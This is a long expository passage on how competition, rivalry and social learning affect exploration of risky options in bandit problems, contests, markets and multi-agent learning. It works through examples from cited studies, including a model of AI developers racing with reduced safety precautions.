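Brânzei and Peres also proved that self-interested players benefit from each other. If s lies between the threshold for rivals and G, each player gets a strictly higher expected reward than a single learner would. In the example, this certainly holds for safe payoffs between 0.58 and 0.70. The result applies to perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and can't rely on threats they wouldn't want to carry out.

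The argument borrows a strategy from the rivals' game. If Bob got only as much as a single learner, he could instead wait until Alice explores and then play as if he wanted to beat her. At these safe payoffs, whoever explores first loses to such an opponent, so Bob would get more than Alice on average. Alice can always earn a single learner's reward by ignoring him, so Bob would get more than that. He would therefore have a reason to change his strategy, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

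So the two players can't always make identical choices, because then neither would learn anything from the other. They could make identical choices in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where each threatens to use the safe option forever if the other departs from the plan. But neither player would want to carry out this threat if the risky option looked promising.

This theorem is about rewards rather than the number of trials, so it doesn't show that the pair is more likely than one learner to identify the better option.

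### Agreement without knowledge

Rothschild also asked whether the sellers in his study would all end up choosing the same price. Masaki Aoyagi later showed that two self-interested players with two risky options settle on the same one, under certain assumptions about how good the options may be. Brânzei and Peres proved a similar result for one safe and one risky option, for both self-interested players and pure rivals. In every Nash equilibrium, the two players eventually choose the same option in every round, as long as the risky option is not exactly as good as the safe one.

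If Alice and Bob are self-interested and Alice uses the risky option infinitely often, she eventually learns how good it is and continues only if it is better than the safe one. Bob sees her continue, draws the same conclusion and joins her. If both eventually stop exploring, they both end up on the safe option.

If Alice and Bob are rivals, Alice might avoid the better option for a time so that Bob doesn't discover it. But any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they can't both benefit from repeatedly choosing the worse option. As they gather more results, at least one of them will see that doing so isn't helping.

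The players may eventually agree on an option that is not the best one, as Branzei and Peres (2021) point out in the published version. When the safe payoff in the example is 0.65, pure rivals agree from the first round because neither ever tries the risky option. An observer who saw many pairs of rivals avoid the same option would learn nothing about its quality from their agreement.

Partners don't always settle on the same option. Suppose both players know that the risky option is better. Bob uses it except in, say, every tenth round, and Alice threatens to use the safe option forever if he changes this pattern. Bob cares about Alice's reward as well as his own, so if β is high enough he sticks to the pattern, although both would prefer to use the better option all the time. The threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would harm both Alice and Bob. The example therefore shows a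 weakness of Nash equilibrium as a prediction, not how sensible partners would behave. Brânzei and Peres found similar cycles with credible threats only for players so spiteful that they mind the other's gains more than they value their own (κ below −1).

### What the result depends on

The copying argument applies only when both players face the same risky option. If the quality of Alice's option is independent of the quality of Bob's, he gains nothing by copying her. Each rival then gets as far ahead as possible by maximising their own reward, so both explore exactly as a single learner would.

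The speed of copying also matters. If Bob could follow Alice only after ten rounds instead of one, the general limit in the example would rise from 0.607 to 0.693, close to the single learner's 0.703. This figure is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the rivals would explore more. Brânzei and Peres leave open whether a patent could increase exploration, either by temporarily barring the other player from the option or by giving the first explorer part of the other's reward.

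The theorems cover two players at three values of κ. Most competitors fall between pure rivalry and self-interest, and nobody has proved that exploration increases steadily with κ. With more than two rivals, each might care about their lead over the average of the others. If everyone else copied the first explorer, that explorer would fall behind by the same amount as with two players, so nobody exploring would still be an equilibrium. But the proof that rivals never explore above the threshold in any equilibrium works only for two players.

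For larger groups of self-interested agents, *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes a mechanism that uses access to information as its only incentive, without payments or binding contracts. No agent can gain by being the only one to depart from it. The mechanism depends on agents caring about their own results, because pure rivals, who care only about their lead over others, would have no use for information that reached all of them equally.

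The players must also know the prior, the safe payoff and the discount factor, and each must expect the other to play optimally. The loss that deters Alice is often small. At a safe payoff of 0.6, if she followed the simple plan described earlier, she would end up 0.07 behind a rival who copied her but 0.2 ahead of one who never explored. The trial would be worth making if she thought there was even a 30% chance that Bob wouldn't react. Real rivals who underestimate each other may therefore explore more than the theorem predicts.

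A failure in this model pays nothing but does no damage. The results also extend to harm that falls only on the explorer, as long as the explorer can carry on afterwards. Suppose the risky option pays 1 for a success and −1.5 for a failure, while the safe option pays 0. Adding 1.5 to every payoff and dividing by 2.5 changes these to 1, 0 and 0.6. With the uniform prior and β = 0.9, a single learner would try this risky option, but two pure rivals would not.

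If the harm falls equally on both players, rivalry can have the opposite effect. Suppose the safe option gives 0.45, and every failure of the risky option reduces both players' payoffs by 1, whoever caused it. A single learner facing the same harm would not explore, because the same kind of conversion gives a safe payoff of 0.725, which is above G. Pure rivals ignore the shared harm, since it doesn't change who is ahead. Each compares an expected 0.5 from the risky option with 0.45 from the safe one, so both explore. Including the harm from both players' failures, each player's expected payoff in the first round is −0.5, compared with 0.45 if both had chosen the safe option.

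## Competition for users, prizes and first place

Pure rivals explore little because a competitor can copy whatever works. Many competitors can't copy each other so easily. They compete for customers, who go elsewhere if the service is poor, or for a prize that only the first to succeed can win. Competition for customers tends to discourage exploration, while a race for a prize can lead competitors to explore more than a lone learner would. Both kinds of competitor may also start using a dangerous option before anyone has tested it.

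### Losing users by exploring

An online service learns mostly from its own users. A search engine has to test a new ranking method on some of them, who may get worse results than usual. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) models two firms that learn this way. Users arrive one at a time and each chooses a firm. The firm picks one of several options for that user and sees how well it works, but learns nothing from the other firm's users. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives, and wants to attract as many users as possible.

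Users know both firms' algorithms and their own place in the queue, but not how earlier users fared. If users always choose the firm with the higher expected reward, neither firm can do better than to use the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best and never explores on purpose.

Suppose the safe option succeeds with probability 0.6, and the risky option's success probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Firm A is greedy and always uses the safe option. Firm B tries the risky option on its first user and keeps it only if it succeeds. B's first user has a 0.5 chance of success, and each later user has a 0.633 chance. The first user to arrive chooses A, because 0.6 is better than 0.5. B has then learned nothing, so the next user faces the same choice and also picks A, as does everyone after them. Nobody ever tries the risky option, although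 a single learner with β = 0.9 would.

The general proof follows the same steps. When a firm's algorithm first departs from the greedy choice, it offers a lower expected reward and loses that user to the greedy firm. The greedy firm's service can only improve with more data, while the other firm gets no new data and its service stays the same, so that firm never wins users back.

The outcome changes if some users choose a firm at random. Suppose a tenth of them do, so that B gets 5% of users whatever it offers. By the time user 29 arrives, B has probably had at least one user, and its expected reward exceeds 0.6. From then on, everyone who compares the firms chooses B. Mansour and colleagues proved that with enough time a sufficiently better algorithm always wins in this way. However, a firm can beat any non-greedy algorithm by copying it and occasionally making a greedy choice instead, so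 usually no pair of algorithms is stable unless the choice of algorithms is limited.

### Simulated competition

Real users rarely know a firm's algorithm, but they may know its reputation. *Competing Bandits: The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) simulated users who choose the firm with the higher average reward over its last 100 users. Each firm had ten options to learn about, and 2,000 users arrived. Both firms served some warm-up users before the competition began.

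One of the algorithms was Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. It learns much faster than the greedy algorithm in the long run. The table shows its average market share against a greedy firm in three kinds of problem.

| Success rates of the ten options | 20 warm-up users | 250 warm-up users | 500 warm-up users |
|---|---|---|---|
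| Many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 0.7, the rest at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With only 20 warm-up users, the better algorithm lost in the first two problems because its early experiments damaged its reputation. It won in the third, where no option was bad enough for exploring to do much harm. In that problem, the greedy firm either found the best option and did slightly better than its rival, or got stuck on an inferior option and did much worse.

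The firm that took an early lead often kept it. In the first problem with 20 warm-up users, successive users last chose different firms after an average of 68 users out of 2,000. In at least half of the runs, every user chose the same firm. Aridor and colleagues call this a death spiral, in which a firm that falls behind loses the users it needs to improve.

Adding users who chose at random helped the better algorithm gain share, but slowly. When a tenth of users chose at random, its share in the first problem was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, it stayed at about 30%.

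Adding more greedy firms didn't help either, and in the simulations it slightly lowered users' average reward. One might expect the opposite, because if several firms learn separately, at least one of them could find a good option and attract everybody.

### The advantage of starting first

A firm that enters the market early can explore before users have anywhere else to go. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm a head start of 200 users in the problem with many very high and very low success rates. Against a greedy newcomer, this firm kept 88% of later users if it explored with Thompson sampling, but only 70% if it was also greedy. The newcomer's best choice was the greedy algorithm.

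The head start gives the first firm both data and a reputation. In the simulation, a first firm using Thompson sampling won 85% of users against a greedy newcomer when it kept its data but not its early reputation, and 66% when it kept the reputation but not the data. Data collected by exploring can thus protect a firm from competitors as well as improve its service.

Aridor and colleagues describe the relationship between competition and exploration as an inverted U. Firms adopt the better algorithm when competition is moderate, but not when they have no competitors or when users leave at the first sign of worse service. The evidence is stronger for the case where users leave quickly than for monopoly. The monopolist in the simulations has no reason to explore only because the model assumes that it cares about its number of users, who can't leave, and that the greedy algorithm is cheaper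 to run. If it cared about how well its users did, it would choose the best algorithm.

The model also leaves out prices. A firm that could offer early users a discount might compensate them for taking part in its experiments and avoid the death spiral.

### Racing for a prize

In a race, a firm's early failures don't matter as long as it is the first to succeed. *Contests for Experimentation* by Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) examines prizes for innovations that may turn out to be impossible. One of its examples is the $1 million Netflix offered in 2006 for making its film recommendations 10% more accurate.

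As in the breakthrough model, each unit of effort produces a success at rate λ if the innovation is feasible and never otherwise. Effort costs c per unit, there is no discounting, and the first contestant to succeed wins a prize w. When everyone hears of a success at once, a contestant keeps working as long as the expected reward, λqw, is at least c. The cutoff is therefore

q = c / (λw).

This cutoff is the same for one contestant as for ten, so the chance of missing a feasible innovation is also the same. But ten contestants finish in a tenth of the time. Free-riding doesn't slow them down, because the losers in a winner-takes-all race gain nothing from somebody else's success.

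Competitors in a race put in more total effort than a lone learner would if winning is worth more to each of them than success would be to the lone learner. This happens when the winner takes business from the losers. Suppose two firms each earn 1 per unit of time from an existing product. A new product, if feasible, would earn its inventor 3 and leave the other firm with nothing. Research costs each firm 0.4 per unit of time, and ρ = 1.

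A single company that owned both firms would gain 1 from the new product, because its income would rise from 2 to 3. It would stop research when its belief fell to 0.4. A separate firm would gain 2, because its income would rise from 1 to 3, so it would continue at least until its belief fell to 0.2. With a starting belief of 1/2, the single company misses a feasible product with probability 2/3 and the two rivals with probability at most 1/4. Below a belief of 0.4, however, the rivals spend more on research than they can together expect to gain. In *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning on the Tradeoff between R&D*, Besanko and Wu (2013) study the choice between rivalry and cooperation in research.

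More effort doesn't always produce more knowledge. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that a firm in a race benefits when its rivals work in the wrong direction. It therefore keeps quiet about dead ends, and its rivals waste time on projects it has already found hopeless. As with isolated accident records, the group has learned less than the total number of trials suggests.

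Failures that become known can discourage competitors, which makes the race easier for anyone who continues. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) give the example of the astronomer Didier Queloz, who had to decide whether to search for planets outside the solar system after others had found nothing. The earlier failures made success look less likely but had also driven many competitors away. He searched anyway, and his discovery with Michel Mayor earned them a share of the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics.

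### Hiding progress and sharing the prize

The organiser of a contest can also decide what contestants learn about each other. Hiding results keeps them from being discouraged by others' failures, but in a winner-takes-all contest they may then worry that someone else has already won the prize. Halac and colleagues found that the organiser can remove this worry by dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeds before the deadline.

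Suppose two contestants can each make one attempt in each of two periods. The innovation is feasible with probability 1/2, in which case an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. An attempt costs 9 and the prize is 100. Under all four rules below, both contestants make the first attempt. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to a contestant whose first one failed, if the other contestant would also try again after a failure. For the public rules, the values apply when both first attempts failed.

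| Prize rule | Results | Expected reward from a second attempt | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | public | 5.8 | 42% |
| Equal shares | public | 5.8 | 42% |
| Winner takes all | hidden | 4.8 | 42% |
| Equal shares | hidden | 9.9 | 49% |

Only the last rule makes the second attempt worth its cost of 9. If the other contestant has failed, the innovation is probably impossible, but if the other has succeeded, it is certainly feasible and a success still earns half the prize. A contestant who doesn't know which has happened finds it worthwhile to continue because the other may have succeeded. A lone contestant with the same prize would make both attempts and succeed with probability 42%, so the pair learns more than one learner would.

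When effort is continuous, hiding the results and sharing the prize equally is better than a public winner-takes-all contest if λw/N is at least c, meaning that a contestant would continue even if all the others had already succeeded. This design is never better if λw/2 is less than c. Between these two cases, the organiser may do best to stay silent until a certain number of contestants have succeeded and then announce that they have.

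The gain can be small in absolute terms. In one example that Halac and colleagues calculate, the innovation is feasible with probability 0.95. Three contestants with hidden results and equal shares miss a feasible innovation about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 2% in the public contest. Hiding results also wastes effort, because contestants continue after one of them has succeeded. If attempts could injure someone, those extra attempts would cause harm without producing information the organiser needed.

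### When outsiders bear the damage

A firm loses users over harm they notice, but not over harm to people who aren't its customers. In the running example of the accident model, a lone learner that bore all the losses from accidents started exploring at a belief of 1/3. If outsiders bear a quarter of the loss from each accident, the learner loses only 1.5 per unit of time from a bad option instead of 2, and starts exploring at a belief of 1/5.

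If outsiders bear more than half of the harm, the learner is better off with the risky option than the safe one, even if the risky option is dangerous. The learner therefore tries it whatever their beliefs about it, and continues after an accident has proved to everyone that it is dangerous.

Competition can make this worse if precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution, x, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus x, and the fastest team wins. The winner's system is safe with probability x and otherwise causes a disaster.

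A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. With e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses precaution x, the other team can overtake it only by choosing less than x − d. The other team would then expect a payoff of just under x − d, compared with x(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if ex is greater than d, so the leader can choose a precaution level of at most d/e without giving the other team a reason to overtake.

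With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80% if e = 1 and at least 60% if e = 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions and still win. Adding teams increases the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and his coauthors also found that information about capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take fewer precautions. In the same example, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor the other's would each choose a precaution level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster instead of 67%.

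These calculations exclude losses to outsiders, so the teams would make the same choices even if a disaster harmed a million other people. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that everyone knows how much danger remains at each level of precaution. Nobody learns anything about the hazard before the finish, so the model can't show whether a warning accident would make the teams more careful. It also leaves out regulation and agreements between teams, either of which could change the result.

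### Choosing before testing

In a bandit problem, a learner can test an option only by using it, so a learner that explores a hazardous option less also uses it less. In many real decisions, people can test an option before they commit to it, and competition may lead them to test less and choose hazardous options more often.

In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues (2014) had people play a game in which they could sample the possible outcomes of uncertain options before choosing one. Some played alone and could take as long as they liked. Others had a competitor who might take the better option while they were still sampling. Those with a competitor drew far fewer samples before choosing.

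An example shows why a quick choice can be sensible for the individual. Suppose one of two options causes harm in 10% of cases and the other never does. Samples are free and harmless, and only the final choice counts. A person who draws one sample from each option will see no harm 90% of the time and have to guess, so they pick the hazardous option 45% of the time. After 20 samples from each, this falls to 6%.

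A competitor who chooses after one sample from each option gets the safe one 55% of the time, leaving the slower player with the hazardous one. The slower player could have cut their chance of getting the hazardous option to 45% by choosing first after a single sample. Both players therefore have a reason to hurry, although either would be much safer playing alone. *Adaptive Exploration under Competitive Pressure* (2018), which used a variant of the game, notes that always acting first can pay off in a competitive world even if it sometimes means betting on a poor option.

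People may hurry more than competition requires. In *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition*, Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues used a version of the Tiger Problem, in which a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which to open. Relative to the computed optimum, participants gathered less information when competing than when cooperating. If each sound correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time, waiting for two sounds that agree, instead of acting on one, reduces the chance of opening the wrong door from 15% to 3%.

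## Learning algorithms that abandon risky options too early

Most of the players described so far work out what a trial is worth and anticipate what others will do. Many people, firms and computer programs follow a simpler rule of repeating what has gone well and dropping what has gone badly. This rule can make a learner give up a good option after a few bad results, even when learning alone. In a group, one learner's bad luck can also discourage others from trying that option.

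### The hot stove effect

Learners who repeat their successes come to undervalue options that at first seem worse than they are. This bias most strongly affects risky and novel options. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

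Suppose the safe option pays 0, and the risky option gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. A learner tries the risky option once and continues as long as its results so far average at least 0. Half the time, the first result is a loss. The learner then switches to the safe option and never gets another result that could correct its estimate of −1 for the risky one.

Others abandon the risky option later, after a run of losses. Let x be the probability that a learner's total, currently 0, eventually falls below 0. A loss takes the total below 0 at once. A gain raises it to 2, and it must then fall by 1 three times, which happens with probability x³. So x = ½ + ½x³, which gives x = 0.62, meaning the learner abandons the better option 62% of the time. Across many such learners, the final estimates of the risky option average −0.33, although its true average is 0.5.

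A lucky start does less lasting damage than an unlucky one. If the risky option instead gained 1 or lost 2, a learner with a few early gains would keep choosing it, and further results would lower its estimate. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes this asymmetry and extends it to learners who still choose a disliked option, but less often. In the first example, suppose the learner makes one more trial after an initial loss but nine more after an initial gain. Its final estimate then averages 0.20, well below the option's true average of 0.5.

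This learner drops an option only when its estimate of the option falls below 0, though the bias can look like a dislike of risk. It would never drop an option that paid 1 or 0 with equal probability, because no run of results could bring the estimate below 0. That option is also risky and has the same average as the one in the example.

The same rule leads to too little caution when disasters are rare. An option that gains 1 in 99% of trials and loses 200 in the rest loses about 1 per trial on average. The learner still uses it until the first accident, which takes 100 trials on average to occur. How soon the learner abandons a hazardous option therefore depends on how early the harm tends to appear.

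Denrell and March found that learners are more willing to take up risky and new options if they adapt slowly, act imprecisely or remember less reliably. Such learners also stay longer with poor options. If the learner in the example always made ten trials before judging the risky option, it would abandon the good version 24% of the time instead of 62%. But with the version that gains 1 or loses 2, it would lose at least 5 on average, compared with 1.6 under the original rule.

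Le Mens and Denrell (2011) showed that people can form biased judgments even when they process their information perfectly and know how it came to them. The breakthrough model gives an idea of how. In the running example, a single learner starts with a belief of 1/2 that the risky option is good. A quarter of such learners succeed and end with a belief of 1, while the other three quarters give up with a belief of 1/3. Their beliefs still average 1/2, so they make no systematic error, but most of them end up more pessimistic than they began.

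*Hot Stove Effect*, an online overview of this research, describes several studies of people. Dittmar and Duchin found in 2016 that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the executives may have learned something true about risk, or cautious firms may have been more likely to hire them. The overview also cites work by Fetchenhauer and Dunning on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts strangers avoids them, so doesn't find out that most would have behaved well.

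### How company changes what a learner tries

Other people can break this pattern by leading a learner to retry an option it had abandoned. Denrell and Le Mens (2007), in *Interdependent Sampling and Social Influence*, proposed an explanation of social influence that does not require people to want to agree with others. In their account, other people's attitudes affect only which activities and objects a person encounters.

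Suppose two friends try a new restaurant. On each visit, each friend gains 2 or loses 1, independently and with equal probability, as in the earlier example. Each judges the restaurant only by their own meals and is willing to go back as long as those meals average at least 0. The outcome depends on how they decide where to eat.

| How the friends decide | Chance that they eventually stop going |
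|---|---|
| Each goes alone | 62% for each |
| Both go if either is willing | about 31% |
| Both go only if both are willing | 85% |

Eating together corrects the bias if either friend can bring the other along, because a friend who was unlucky at first has more meals there and often changes their mind. But if either can refuse for both, the bias spreads, because one person's bad luck ends the visits of someone who was enjoying them. Neither friend adopts the other's opinion in either case.

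A group can stop trying an option because it is unpopular. Denrell and Le Mens (2016) studied groups whose members are more likely to try popular options. If most members come to dislike an option by chance, everyone in the group becomes unlikely to try it again, so their opinions don't change. The group ends up with a strong majority view that may be wrong.

Learners are especially likely to abandon an option too early if it rarely succeeds but yields a large gain when it does. Suppose an option gains 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 1, for an average gain of 0.8. If each member of a group of 100 tries it once, about 70 will dislike it. If members then return only to options the majority likes, the group will almost certainly drop it. If they had learned alone, about a quarter of them would have kept using it permanently.

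Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues (2019) showed that extra exposure to an option through other people can make a person's evaluation of it more positive or more negative, depending on how the exposure interacts with their earlier evaluations. Exposure helps most when it reaches people who had been avoiding the option, for example when an employer assigns them to it. But if the option really is dangerous, the assignment exposes them to a harm they had learned to avoid.

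### Greedy choices from a shared record

The friends in the example each relied on their own experience. Pooling everyone's results helps, but it doesn't solve the problem if nobody explores for the benefit of later users. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier results, choose one of two options and leave. Each customer picks whichever option looks best at that moment, so the group behaves like the greedy firms in the previous section.

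A very short record can lead customers to abandon the better option permanently. Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50% of the time, and the record starts with one result for each. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A's first trial fails and B's succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's will always stay above 0, so every later customer chooses B and nobody finds out that A is better.

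When the two success rates are too close to tell apart from the initial record, a longer record helps only modestly. The failure probability that Banihashem and colleagues can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of initial results for each option, so a hundred times as many results make it only ten times smaller.

They also show that when customers start with a correct prior and update it by Bayes' rule, there is a chance that no customer ever tries the option that looked worse at the start, however many customers arrive. This probability is at least the difference between the two options' expected success rates at the start.

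The proof tracks the group's estimate of how much better the first option is than the second. Suppose this estimate starts at 0.1. Results move it up and down but don't change its average, even if we stop the process when someone first tries the second option. People try the second option only if they think the first is no better, so the estimate is then 0 or below. The estimate can never exceed 1, so for its average to stay at 0.1, the probability that nobody ever tries the second option must be at least 0.1.

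The true probability can be much higher. Suppose customers start with a Beta(3, 2) prior for the first option, which gives it an expected success rate of 0.6, and consider every success rate of the second equally likely. If ties go to the second option, customers try it as soon as the first option's failures outnumber its successes. When the first option's true success rate p is above 1/2, the chance that this never happens is (2p − 1)/p, and otherwise it is zero. Averaged over the prior, this chance is 0.375. In about 9% of cases, nobody ever tries the second option although it is better, and the loss in those cases grows in proportion to the number of customers.

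A patient single learner with the same information would rarely make this mistake, because it would later benefit from its own trials. The greedy group therefore learns less than one such learner, even though its members share what they know and don't compete. Unlike the free-riders described earlier, who held back because someone else might explore, these customers wouldn't explore even if they knew that nobody else would.

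The group can fail even if customers aren't perfectly neutral. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer judge an option by any number within √(η/n) of its average result, where n is now the number of results on record for that option and η sets how far a customer's judgment may stray. With η = 1 and 16 results, an optimist could add up to 0.25 to the average and a pessimist could subtract up to 0.25. The probability of failure is still at least e^(−cη), where c doesn't depend on the number of customers. A fixed degree of optimism therefore makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. With any degree of pessimism, the guaranteed minimum probability of failure is about the same as with neutrality.

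UCB1, a standard exploring algorithm, avoids the problem by making the optimistic bonus grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A group can get much of this benefit even if only a fraction of customers are optimists, because they try the neglected option often enough to improve the record, and the others then follow the evidence. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the optimists' share affects only a part of the group's loss that doesn't grow with the number of customers.

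The result has important exceptions. If customers differ enough in their needs, some will choose each option for their own reasons, so data accumulates on every option without anyone exploring on purpose. Greedy choice can also work well when there are very many options and a large share are nearly as good as the best.

### Giving each user several attempts

People often make several choices in a row, so they can benefit from their own trials. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give each user a short series of m attempts. One of their examples is a person who tries several prompts to get an image from an AI system and keeps the best result. Each user sees everything that earlier users tried and plans their series optimally.

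Suppose one option is known to succeed 55% of the time, and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A user with one attempt would never choose the unknown option. A user with three attempts who wants to maximize successes should start with it, because this gives 1.725 expected successes instead of 1.65. But if the first attempt fails, the option's estimated success rate drops to 1/3. Starting with it would then give the next user only 1.43 expected successes, so neither that user nor anyone after them tries it again. Half of all groups drop the unknown option after one failed trial, and in a fifth of those groups it was the better option.

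In the general model, both options are unknown, each attempt has a small cost, and users may skip an attempt. Banihashem and colleagues proved that, with probability at least qᵐ, the group abandons the better option after a limited number of trials, where q is a positive number that depends only on users' initial beliefs. A user may try an option that currently looks worse, because an early success would make it worth using for the rest of the series. But after enough early failures, even a perfect run in the remaining attempts could not make it look better than the alternative, so no later user has a reason to try it.

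The proof covers users who care about their total successes, their best result or their worst. For example, someone who uses a driver-assistance system and above all wants to avoid a crash cares about the worst result. The guarantee weakens quickly as m grows, but nobody knows how fast the true probability of failure falls, so long series may prevent most failures in practice.

In one odd case of the model, exploration can happen by accident. Suppose users care only about their best result, lose nothing by making an attempt and cannot skip one. After one success, a user's remaining attempts make no difference to them, so they might as well choose at random. These random attempts keep adding results for both options, and the group eventually learns which is better.

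### When a partner's exploration looks like danger

When learners act together, an action can also turn out badly because a partner was trying something else. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game to study this problem. Two players each choose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the cell where their choices meet. Each average is a player's expected payoff from an action if the partner chooses at random.

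| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Column player's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The players want the same thing, and their best outcome pays 11. But while both are still exploring, each player's first action loses more than 6 on average, and only the third action gains on average. Two learners who track only the results of their own actions therefore tend to choose row 3 and column 3, which pays 5.

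From there they can improve one step at a time. The row player does better by switching to row 2, which pays 6, and the column player then does better by switching to column 2, which pays 7. They can't improve further one step at a time, because reaching 11 requires both to change at once, and a player who switches to row 1 or column 1 alone causes a loss of 30. Row 1 would be the row player's best choice only if the column player chose column 1 more than about 73% of the time and column 2 otherwise.

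Row 1 gives the best result in the game with the right partner, but a learner who ignores the partner's effect on the outcome will record it as dangerous. Unlike in the bandit models, more exploration by one learner makes the other's evidence worse.

If the players can see each other's actions, they can keep a separate estimate for each of the nine cells. Claus and Boutilier found that this isn't enough, because a player who believes the partner will probably choose column 2 still has no reason to choose row 1. They suggested more optimistic exploration, and researchers later developed this idea in several ways.

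One method judges an action by the best result it has ever given. Row 1 then scores 11, row 2 scores 7 and row 3 scores 5, so the row player chooses row 1, and the column player chooses column 1 for the same reason. This works if each cell always gives the same payoff. But if the cell worth 7 instead gave 14 or 0 with equal probability, both players would prefer their second actions, although together these still average only 7.

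Hysteretic learning, which is less extreme, raises an estimate quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one. If the row player moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards a better result but only a hundredth of the way towards a worse one, its estimates for the three rows against a random partner settle around 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so row 1 now looks best. Hysteretic learning can still overrate a gamble. At the same rates, it would value the coin toss between 14 and 0 at about 12.7. Lenient learning, a related method, ignores most bad results at first and fewer as the partner becomes more predictable.

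Many current systems train agents together, using a shared estimate of how good each combination of actions is, and then let them act separately. Some popular versions build this estimate from a score for each agent's own action and assume that a higher individual score never makes the combination worse. That assumption fails in the climbing game. Row 1 is better than row 2 if the partner chooses column 1 but worse if the partner chooses column 2, so no fixed ranking of the rows is right.

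The climbing game remains a useful test for this reason. When Georgios Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine standard algorithms on it in 2021, most settled on the outcome worth 7. Filippos Christianos, Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht later proposed Pareto Actor-Critic, a method in which each learner assumes that the others will choose whatever is best for that learner. With this method, learners reach the outcome worth 11, but the assumption is sound only if everyone prefers the same outcome.

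Optimistic methods are also risky if the action itself is hazardous. They treat bad results as a partner's mistakes, but a learner can't always tell those from losses caused by the action itself. A learner that remembered only its best results would rate an action that gave a reward of 12 nine times out of ten and a loss of 1,000 otherwise above anything in the climbing game.

### Free-riding measured as regret

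Much of the research on "multi-player bandits" deals with a different problem, in which users of a few radio channels try to avoid choosing the same one. Fewer researchers have studied how much a learner benefits from watching another. They usually measure this by regret, without discounting future rewards.

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares a self-reliant learner, who uses only its own results, with a free-rider who watches it. To perform well in every problem, the self-reliant learner must keep testing the options that look worse, or it would be too likely to dismiss the best one by mistake. The number of times it tries each of them must grow at least in proportion to log t, where t is the number of rounds. Its regret grows at the same rate, so it is about twice as large after a million rounds as after a thousand.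 The free-rider's regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

The free-rider divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of period j, it checks whether the other learner has tried every option at least γj times, where γ is a constant that must be larger when the two best options are closer together. If so, it spends the whole period using the option with the best average. Otherwise, it first makes the missing trials itself.

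The limit exists because the chance of choosing wrongly falls faster than the periods grow. Suppose this chance is 1/4ʲ in period j, which lasts 2ʲ rounds. The expected number of rounds spent on a wrong choice is then 1/2 in the first period, 1/4 in the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.

Jung and colleagues showed that if the self-reliant learner is reliably good enough, the free-rider only needs to see how many times it uses each option, not its results. A competent learner spends most of its time on the best option, so the free-rider can identify that option from the counts. Free-riding is harder when people have different needs. A diner who cares about noise can learn little from the favourite restaurant of someone who doesn't, so a free-rider here has to know both the other diners' tastes and their results.

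In this setting, free-riding does not reduce what the group learns, because the self-reliant learner runs the same trials whether or not others are watching. Free-riding is still unfair, because one learner takes all the risks of exploring. Exploration stops if the self-reliant learner also decides to wait for someone else.

### Using information to reward exploration

*Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, by Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, addresses this weakness with the mechanism mentioned earlier, in which access to information is the only incentive. Without it, a group can get stuck in poor equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In one, all agents learn alone and share nothing. In another, a single agent explores and shares its findings with everyone, while the others contribute nothing.

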